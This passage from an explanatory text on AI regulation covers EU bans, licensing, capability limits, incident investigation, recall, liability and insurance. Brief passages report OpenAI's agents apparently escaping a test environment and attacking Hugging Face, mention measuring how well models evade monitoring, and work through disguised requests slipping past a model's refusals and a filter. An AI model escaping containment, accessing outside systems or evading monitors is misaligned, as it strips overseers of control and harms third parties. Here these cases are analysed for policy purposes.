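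An assessment can lead a company to abandon a system. Amazon began building a recruiting program in 2014 and trained it on ten years of CVs, in which most of the successful applicants were men. In 2015 its team noticed that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon decided not to use the program. Several frameworks, including NIST's and the EU code, provide for such a decision.

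In those cases, though, the organisation that built or wants the system usually makes the decision. Amazon could have kept its program, corrected the most obvious bias and hoped to find the rest later. If harm is hard to trace afterwards, that is a reason to prevent it beforehand, and it supports a ban or a licence at least as well as it supports a risk assessment.

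## Prohibitions, licences and limits on capability

In 2023, Kaminski compared five laws, bills and standards and found no true licensing regime and few bans on any use of AI. She covered the GDPR, the draft AI Act, NIST's framework, the Washington State bill on government algorithms and the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The EU has since put a list of bans into force and added to it. Licences are still rare, although China's filing system works much like a licensing regime. In late 2026, legislators and some large developers also began proposing limits on how capable models may become and how fast companies may improve them.

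### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits selling or using AI systems that:

- manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- score people on their behaviour or personality, leading to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
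- build face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV;
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data;
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, with a few exceptions, such as searching for a missing person.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the high-risk rules.

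A ban applies however low the company judges the risk to be. Suppose the developer of the hiring program adds a feature that watches video interviews and rates how nervous each applicant seems. The ban on inferring emotions at work probably covers recruitment too. If so, the feature would be banned even if the developer showed that it was accurate, treated men and women equally and had a low residual risk. An authority wouldn't have to show that the feature had harmed anyone.

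Qualifying words narrow some of the bans. A police program that combines a profile with verifiable facts linked to a crime may escape the ban on crime prediction, because it doesn't rely "solely" on the profile. The ban on manipulation covers only "significant" harms, and someone has to decide which harms qualify.

The 2026 amendment added two bans, which took effect on 2 December. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They come closer to banning a capability than the rest of Article 5 does, because they concern what a system can produce more than why someone uses it.

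### Why bans seldom cover whole models

A language model that could rate a job applicant's nervousness could also translate the job advertisement or summarise the interview. Banning only the emotion-reading feature would preserve these other uses, which a ban on the model would eliminate. Legislators can also describe a use before anyone builds a system for it, but even a model's developer discovers many of its abilities only by testing the finished model.

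To enforce a ban on particular uses of AI, authorities have to catch the user. An employer that scores thousands of applicants is fairly easy to find, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home isn't. If a model could help that person make a biological weapon, one undetected user might be enough to cause a disaster. The case for restricting the model itself is stronger for such dangers.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction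 risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (2026).

A ban on superintelligence has to stop developers before they build it, so regulators would need a measurement that predicts what a model will be able to do. Developers disagree about which measurement to use.

### Approval before sale

Drug approval is an example of licensing. In the United States, a company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in three phases of human trials. The first phase might involve 50 volunteers, and the third might involve several thousand patients. The company sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which usually aims to decide within about ten months. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

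Before 1962, US drug law required a company to submit safety data, but the company could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept demanding better data on thalidomide, and the United States largely escaped the birth defects that the drug caused in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress began requiring FDA approval before sale, along with evidence that a drug works. The EU code for general-purpose models gives the authorities less power over release than the pre-1962 law did, because a provider can release its model on the day it sends its report.

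A licence shifts the burden of proof, which matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. In the earlier invented trial with 150 beginners, a model raised their success at a laboratory task by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 16. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 21. Suppose the law treats a gain of 10 points or more as too dangerous:

- If the regulator must prove danger, the developer can release the model, because the trial doesn't show a gain of at least 10.
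- If the developer must prove safety, it can't release the model, because the trial doesn't rule out a gain of 10.

To rule it out, with a measured gain of 5 points, the developer would need about 1,540 beginners instead of 150.

### Proposals to license AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced general-purpose models and for some high-risk uses. Congress hasn't adopted it. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further and argue that the law should presume high-risk AI unlawful until its developer justifies it.

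California's AB 1 would let the state suspend a model's release, but would not require a licence. An earlier version of another California bill, SB 813, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed, would have given developers immunity from civil claims if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their system. Developers could still have sold their products without certification. The version that the legislature later passed would create a framework for independent safety assessments, according to *Legislature Approves McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

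Some AI products already need a regulator's permission, and how demanding that requirement is depends on the evidence the regulator accepts. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Most of their makers showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, without running anything like a drug trial. Similarly, a provider under the EU code can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to an older one.

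### Delay, incumbents and the missing test

Large developers release new models several times a year, so with a ten-month review, the public would always be using models that their developers had already surpassed. If a delayed model would have helped doctors find cancers, the delay would harm patients, who are harder to count than the victims of a bad product.

A regulator could limit the delay by requiring licences only for the most capable models or the most dangerous uses. It could also approve routine updates in advance, as the EU AI Act does for changes that a provider plans in its first conformity assessment. Neither measure would do much to reduce the delay for a new frontier model, where both the risks and the benefits of speed are probably greatest.

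Licences can also protect established companies. A trial with 1,540 beginners costs a start-up as much as it costs Google, and a large company can better afford lawyers who know the agency. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal drew this suspicion because OpenAI already had a leading model. A size threshold can exempt small companies. In *RTFB*, a reading of California's newest bills, Mowshowitz (2026) expects critics to call the bills a gift to the leading developers, and replies that the companies they would restrict are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His reply works for rules that apply only to the largest companies, but less well once a smaller company grows past the threshold and needs a licence its rivals already hold.

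A harder objection to answer is that nobody knows what test a model should pass. A drug trial has a defined disease, dose and group of patients, but a test of a general-purpose model has no equivalent, and the quick evaluations now in use provide little evidence about what happens in a real laboratory. Without an agreed test, an agency might approve nearly every model or refuse any that worried its staff.

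This objection is weaker for specific uses. A regulator could license hiring software based on its error rates and its selection rates for men and women, and debate the limits publicly. For general-purpose models, it could start with conditions that don't depend on measuring capability, such as storing the model's parameters securely and containing agents during tests. A licensing system can begin with incomplete tests. The US government began licensing nuclear reactors in the 1950s, long before it adopted numerical safety goals, although inspectors of early reactors at least understood the basic physics of what they were approving.

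### Numerical ceilings on risk

Aviation regulators set a tolerable probability of disaster and require manufacturers to show that an aircraft stays below it. The usual figure for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived it from past accidents. Large aircraft had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about a tenth of them. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, they divided the allowance equally:

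**(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000**

Engineers cannot fly a test aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so they combine the failure rates of parts they can test. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, a tenth of the one-in-a-billion ceiling.

Nuclear regulators judge acceptable risk against the risks people already face. Since 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal has been that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If that risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the reactor should add no more than 5 in 10 million.

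A regulator could copy the aviation method for AI. Suppose it tolerated one catastrophe in 10,000 years from all frontier models together. If 20 models were in use and each could cause a catastrophe in five ways, the limit for each way in each model would be one catastrophe in a million years. These numbers are invented. Setting the real ones would be a political decision that a legislature could debate.

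Showing that a model meets the ceiling would be much harder. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous answer gets through once in a million requests. But attackers look for weaknesses, and a request disguised well enough to fool the model may also fool the filter. If one in ten of the requests that get past the model also gets past the filter, the rate rises to one in 10,000, and an attacker who sends 10,000 requests can expect one success.

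To turn the rate per request into a rate of catastrophes, the developer would also need to know how many people will try to build a weapon and how many would succeed with the answer. There is very little data on either. Aviation regulators have a similar problem with software, and they generally don't assign it a failure probability. Instead, they require stricter development and checking when a software error could have worse consequences.

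The lack of data is a good reason for AI frameworks to use capability tiers instead of probabilities, as the EU code does, but it doesn't explain why developers should define the tiers. An authority could set them and forbid developers from releasing, without specified safeguards, any model that raises beginners' success by 10 points or more. Legislators have so far preferred to rely on developers, partly because developers know more and a fixed test could soon be out of date, and probably also because a published ceiling would make officials answerable for the deaths it allows.

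### OpenAI's proposed stopping point

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick.

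Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The "loss" is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct fragments, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

**loss = average of −ln(p), perplexity = e^loss**

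The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of around 0.76. Lower loss means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 47%. This modest change in loss accompanied a very large change in ability, so a limit based on loss would have to be precise.

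Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), argues that perplexity lets developers compare models and could inform shared safety standards. A METR researcher quoted in the same piece doubted that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone. Developers keep getting more out of each operation, so a fixed threshold such as 10^25 operations allows more capable models every year. A limit on loss would account for these efficiency gains.

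### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them with figures.

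Loss misses what models learn later, in reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good outputs. Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better, shows how large the difference can be:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

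A developer can also change its loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

The first objection rules out a limit based on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability, of how well models evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies could solve the comparison problem by having an independent body keep a secret set of test passages.

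The bigger gap is enforcement. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier or government overseer, whereas Kaplan's reply raises the idea of evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise promises to have outside evaluators check its figures. Without such checks, a company close to an agreed limit would have a strong incentive to understate its model's capabilities. According to Newsweek, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that industry standards aren't enough and that governments should define the safe frontier in law in 2027.

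### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

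The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, Anthropic gave up two or three weeks of pretraining for each day of postponement. The estimate depends on a model of how AI research works, which nobody can test directly. The result is plausible, though, because competitors don't have to wait, and researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run is delayed and then train a better model when it starts.

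The delay could still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own security, but it is a poor substitute for an industry-wide limit. It also suggests that a rule covering only large training runs would miss much of what drives progress.

### California's SB 27 and SB 11

SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027:

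- **A cap on computing for research.** A developer could use only a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- **A waiting period.** For a set time after a frontier model last changed, its developer could train and evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research.

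The cap and the waiting period would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap's percentage or the length of the waiting period.

From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits on the pace of progress, or make developers use a minimum share of their computing for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

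A cap on the percentage of chips used for research would slow research at first, but unlike a fixed cap, it would let a developer expand its research by buying more chips. Suppose a developer has a million chips and uses 600,000 for research. A 40% cap would make it move 200,000 to other work, such as serving customers. If it later bought another million chips, it could use 800,000 for research, more than before the law. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon, who supports other parts of the bill, worries about this kind of cap.

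Lifland and colleagues, who support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, worry most that models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits. By the earlier rule of thumb, a new model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data would fall below this threshold. Methods are improving so quickly that such a model might do research better than the larger, older models a company would otherwise have to use. Developers could also choose how to count their computing, and start-ups could do research with a large developer's newest model without any waiting period.

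Under the bill, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research, safety and customers, but independent verification would become compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The maximum fine for each violation and each day would be the higher of $1 million and a percentage of worldwide revenue that the bill also leaves blank.

Supporters of a legal limit argue that competition stops companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the bill's launch that companies know the danger but "are not willing to risk falling behind", as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. A law that binds every large developer in the state reduces that fear. But it doesn't bind developers in China, and a slowdown that lets a less careful competitor catch up could make things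 worse.

Lifland and colleagues hope, quite optimistically, that the bill might gain a year or so for safety research and for federal and international agreements. They also fear it will come too late. One of them has a median forecast of May 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, a month after the cap would begin. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028, so starting the cap in April 2027 would require two-thirds of each house to vote to treat the bill as urgent.

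Governor Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have expressed support for new AI safety measures, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but writes that he wouldn't have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. That danger remains, because the Office of Emergency Services would decide how fast some of the world's most valuable companies may do research.

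According to Mowshowitz, SB 11 would go further by imposing an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) attributes the proposed pause to Senator Jerry McNerney.

A moratorium on self-improvement avoids the percentages that SB 27 leaves blank, but legislators would have to define self-improvement. An engineer who asks a model to fix one line of training code is using AI to build AI, and so is a company whose agents design, run and judge every experiment unsupervised. A ban covering the engineer would stop almost all current work at the leading developers, but a ban limited to unsupervised research might stop nothing, because a company could assign one engineer to supervise.

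## Monitoring, recall, liability and redress

Bans, licences and capability limits are meant to prevent harm. When harm happens anyway, someone has to notice it, find its cause, stop it from spreading and compensate the people it hurt. Kaminski found in 2023 that AI risk rules made too little use of monitoring and recalls, and included no compensation. Monitoring has improved since then, but progress on recalls and compensation has been slower.

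### Reporting an incident and investigating it

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report certain incidents by set deadlines. A report alerts the authorities, but a company with only days to write it often won't know the cause of the incident yet.

In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident, determines its probable cause and recommends changes (NTSB, *Annual Report to Congress*, 2025). Its investigators go to the site, read the flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff. The NTSB can't make rules, so the Federal Aviation Administration does that afterwards, as *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) explains. After an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided in January 2025, the NTSB made 74 findings and 50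 recommendations, then advised members of Congress on a bill to act on them (NTSB, 2026).

No AI framework in the earlier comparison creates such a body. Under the EU AI Act, providers investigate their own serious incidents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report what they find. The code of practice for general-purpose models requires more structured reports. Public databases collect AI failures, such as a chatbot on an eating-disorder helpline that gave callers dieting advice. But their operators can't demand logs or question staff, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they lack aviation's investigative infrastructure.

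A Senate subcommittee, the FTC and a coalition of state attorneys general are investigating the Hugging Face attack, and there are separate inquiries in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn that calling the agents "rogue" directs attention to the model's behaviour and away from the managers who designed the test. Most of these investigators are looking for violations of the law, so OpenAI's staff have good reason to say as little as possible. An accident investigator, by contrast, would mainly want to know how to prevent another escape.

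*Beyond Training* (2026) draws on a proposal to bring two aviation principles into the EU AI Act: separating incident reports from liability, and giving investigations to an independent authority. It warns that when the same organisation plays several roles, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* instead proposes an agency that could both investigate an AI incident and order changes. This would be faster, but if the agency had approved a company's safeguards, it might be reluctant to conclude later that they caused the accident.

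### Near misses and missing records

The EU AI Act generally doesn't require anyone to report a near miss, such as a medical chatbot recommending ten times the right dose and a pharmacist catching the error before anyone is hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) finds that other high-risk industries routinely collect near misses but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. US pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty if they broke a rule by accident. A similar arrangement for AI would probably produce many more reports than a threat of fines.

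Companies can't rely on software alone to detect incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Investigators also need records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used. Sidhu and colleagues add records of who approved what, which would help an investigator find out whether a manager had ignored a warning. But detailed logs can expose users' private conversations, so a law requiring them would also have to limit who could read them and for how long.

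### What it means to withdraw a model

Most of the best-known chatbots run on their developers' servers. A developer can withdraw such a model within minutes by refusing new requests, restrict it to certain users, or restore an earlier version. But withdrawing it may cause every product built on the model to fail at once. If the hiring program's developer had no substitute, recruiters would have to read the applications themselves, and a hospital that relied on the model could be much worse off.

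A developer that has published its model's weights (the parameters needed to run it) can't recall the model. It can delete the official download and ask hosting sites to do the same, but people will already have copies, including versions they have altered. Nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded the model, so the developer can't contact them all the way a carmaker can write to registered owners. A recall order could still stop companies from selling products based on the model, because authorities can find those companies, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted the model for a crime. When an open-weight model has dangerous capabilities, the decision to release it therefore matters more than any later recall.

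The EU AI Act distinguishes "withdrawal", which stops further supply, from "recall", in which a system is returned, taken out of service or disabled. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Act expressly requires national authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, for example with a recall, but leaves action on general-purpose models to the Commission's discretion. China's regulator can take a service down, and US federal agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with OMB's rules. California's SB 53 includes no power to withdraw a model, though AB 1 would add one.

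### Shutdown thresholds and emergency drills

Kaminski lists three tools that AI rules rarely used: compulsory kill switches, emergency training and plans, and thresholds at which a system must be shut down. The final EU AI Act partly covers the first by requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stop it with a button or something similar. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they will respond to critical safety incidents. None of the frameworks in the comparison table appears to set a numerical threshold for shutdown or to require emergency rehearsals. The EU code comes closest, since it requires a provider to act if a model's risks become unacceptable, but the provider defines the risk tiers.

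A threshold would be practical for some uses. Suppose the employer checks the hiring program after every 2,000 applicants, half of them women, and must switch it off if women's selection rate falls below 0.8 times men's. If the true rates were 16% for women and 24% for men, a single check would trigger the shutdown about 98% of the time. A fair program that selected 20% of both sexes would fail a check less than 1% of the time, or about once every 13 years with twelve checks a year. Nobody has comparable figures for loss of control over an AI agent, so the threshold there would have to be an event, such as any unauthorised access to an outside computer.

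A kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach until nearly a week afterwards, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. US nuclear plants have to hold regular emergency exercises. In a similar exercise, an AI developer could release a harmless agent from its test environment without warning the security team, and measure how long the team took to find and stop it.

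### How damages change a developer's choices

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected $5 million of damage each year:

**(2% − 1%) × $500 million = $5 million**

A developer that would have to pay for the accident saves money by buying the $2 million safeguard, whereas one that only has to document its risks can record the 2% chance of an accident, explain why it accepts it and keep the money. Liability also doesn't require a legislature to know about the safeguard in advance.

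The incentive weakens if victims rarely win. If they could recover only a tenth of their losses on average, the safeguard would save the developer $500,000 but cost $2 million. The incentive also weakens if the developer can't pay. A company worth $100 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguard is worth only about $1 million to it.

A victim suing for negligence must usually prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are difficult to prove with AI. The victim may not know what precautions the company could have taken. The cause can be hard to establish because a model's behaviour can depend on its training, the product built on it and what the user typed, and different companies and people may be responsible for each.

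Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. US courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, and Porcaro argues that they should treat advanced AI the same way. OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay claims and little control over what users do. A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to sell the finished product itself. A law could limit these effects by applying strict liability only to particular dangers, such as attacks by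 a developer's own AI agents.

### The EU's withdrawn proposal and its new product law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. These rules could have helped a woman who sued over a discriminatory hiring program.

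The European Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and said nobody would excuse the charger's maker for being innovative. She wants the rules to cover testing and development too. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But fines under that Act don't compensate victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute described lawmakers' concern that people and businesses aren't fully protected when large developers run dangerous experiments.

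Some victims will get help from the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, and that its developer is liable for defects without proof of fault. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The types of damage covered are limited:

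| Harm | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A defective medical program causes an overdose | Yes |
| An AI agent permanently deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| The same agent deletes a company's customer records | No |
| An investment program loses someone's savings | No |
| An app leaks a user's health data | No, but the GDPR may provide compensation |
| A hiring program marks women down | No |

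The directive wouldn't have helped Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim.

If a patient sues over the overdose and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. The court presumes that the program was defective if the developer refuses, or if the patient shows that the program broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The developer can contest each of these presumptions.

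One defence for developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. They can't escape liability by showing that a software update they controlled introduced the defect later, or simply by listing every possible side effect. The directive also excludes information as such. The maker of a medical chatbot might therefore argue that its wrong answer was information and not a defect in the software, and courts will have to settle that question.

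The directive lets member states decide whether to allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and Finland won't allow it, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). They report that by September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law, and twelve other countries had drafts. A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until it is written into national law, so delays could leave some victims with the old rules.

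### American cases

No court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a compilation of court records (Moen, 2026). The most important ruling so far came in May 2025, when a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia to proceed with most of her claims against Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the company's app as a product for claims about defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

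The parties settled, and the case ended without a trial in October 2026, three days after the company filed for bankruptcy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that the company also had serious revenue problems, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. Anyone who sues a bankrupt developer may recover little.

OpenAI now faces many more suits. Eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In San Francisco, families suing the company allege that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and in some cases suicide (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). Another suit concerns attacks by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic calls liability for autonomous AI an open legal question (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI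 Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Legislators could answer that question, but liability provisions are hard to pass. California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

### Risk assessments as evidence

Documents required by law can become important evidence in a lawsuit. If a manager signed the employer's risk table, with its remaining risk of 8 for women, and changed nothing, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the table to show that the employer knew about the risk. A careful employer could use the same table, with dated test results and the safeguards it added, to show that it acted reasonably.

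Under the new EU product liability law, a court presumes that a product is defective if the law required it to be able to keep logs and it couldn't. But this presumption may not help an injured person if the company made the logs and then lawfully deleted them. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months, while an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Regulators could fix this by requiring companies to keep logs for as long as people can sue.

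An engineer who fears a lawsuit might write "further analysis recommended" instead of "this will probably hurt someone", which helps neither the victim nor the next engineer. To address this, US aviation law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about probable cause out of damages suits but allows the underlying facts as evidence. An AI law could likewise protect an investigator's analysis and still let victims obtain logs and test results. Protecting everything a company reported would go too far, because a developer could then keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it.

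### What insurers could do, and what they are doing

An insurer that covered the $500 million accident would charge at least the expected loss, or $10 million a year for a 2% chance. The safeguard would lower that minimum to $5 million, so the developer would gain from spending $2 million on it. The insurer would also have a reason to check that the safeguard worked. Insurance would help even if the developer were worth only $100 million, but such a company has little reason to buy that much cover unless the law requires it, as it does for drivers. None of the frameworks in the comparison table requires AI developers to be insured.

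Insurers have few past AI accidents from which to estimate the probability of a claim, and many claims may arrive at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and rarely more than $13 million. If every business uses the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and then owe $1 billion.

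Many insurers are looking for ways to avoid covering AI risks. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes any trained system able to create "content or responses". The broadest of the three main exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and other risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

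The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are moving away from policies that cover AI only because they don't mention it. Some now cover it explicitly, but exclusions are more common. Nobody yet knows how many policies contain them. A Verisk executive told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all, while a lawyer expected others to charge an extra premium instead. An extra premium would be more useful for safety, because a business could pay less by reducing its risk.

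### Rights to an explanation and a challenge

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer can make such a decision about a job applicant only with her explicit consent, with legal authorisation, or when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even with consent or a contract, the applicant can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as the decision if another company relies heavily on the score. An employer therefore can't easily avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve whatever the program recommends.

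She can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The same court ruled in 2025 that this means an intelligible account of how the system used her data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. The employer might tell her, for instance, that she would have reached the top fifth without her two-year career break.

The draft AI Act that Kaminski examined contained no individual rights. Article 86 of the final Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most uses on the high-risk list and applies even if a person made the decision with the system's help. The GDPR's rule often doesn't apply in such cases. Article 86 gives no right to a different decision, however. Colorado's new law also provides for explanations, as well as human review.

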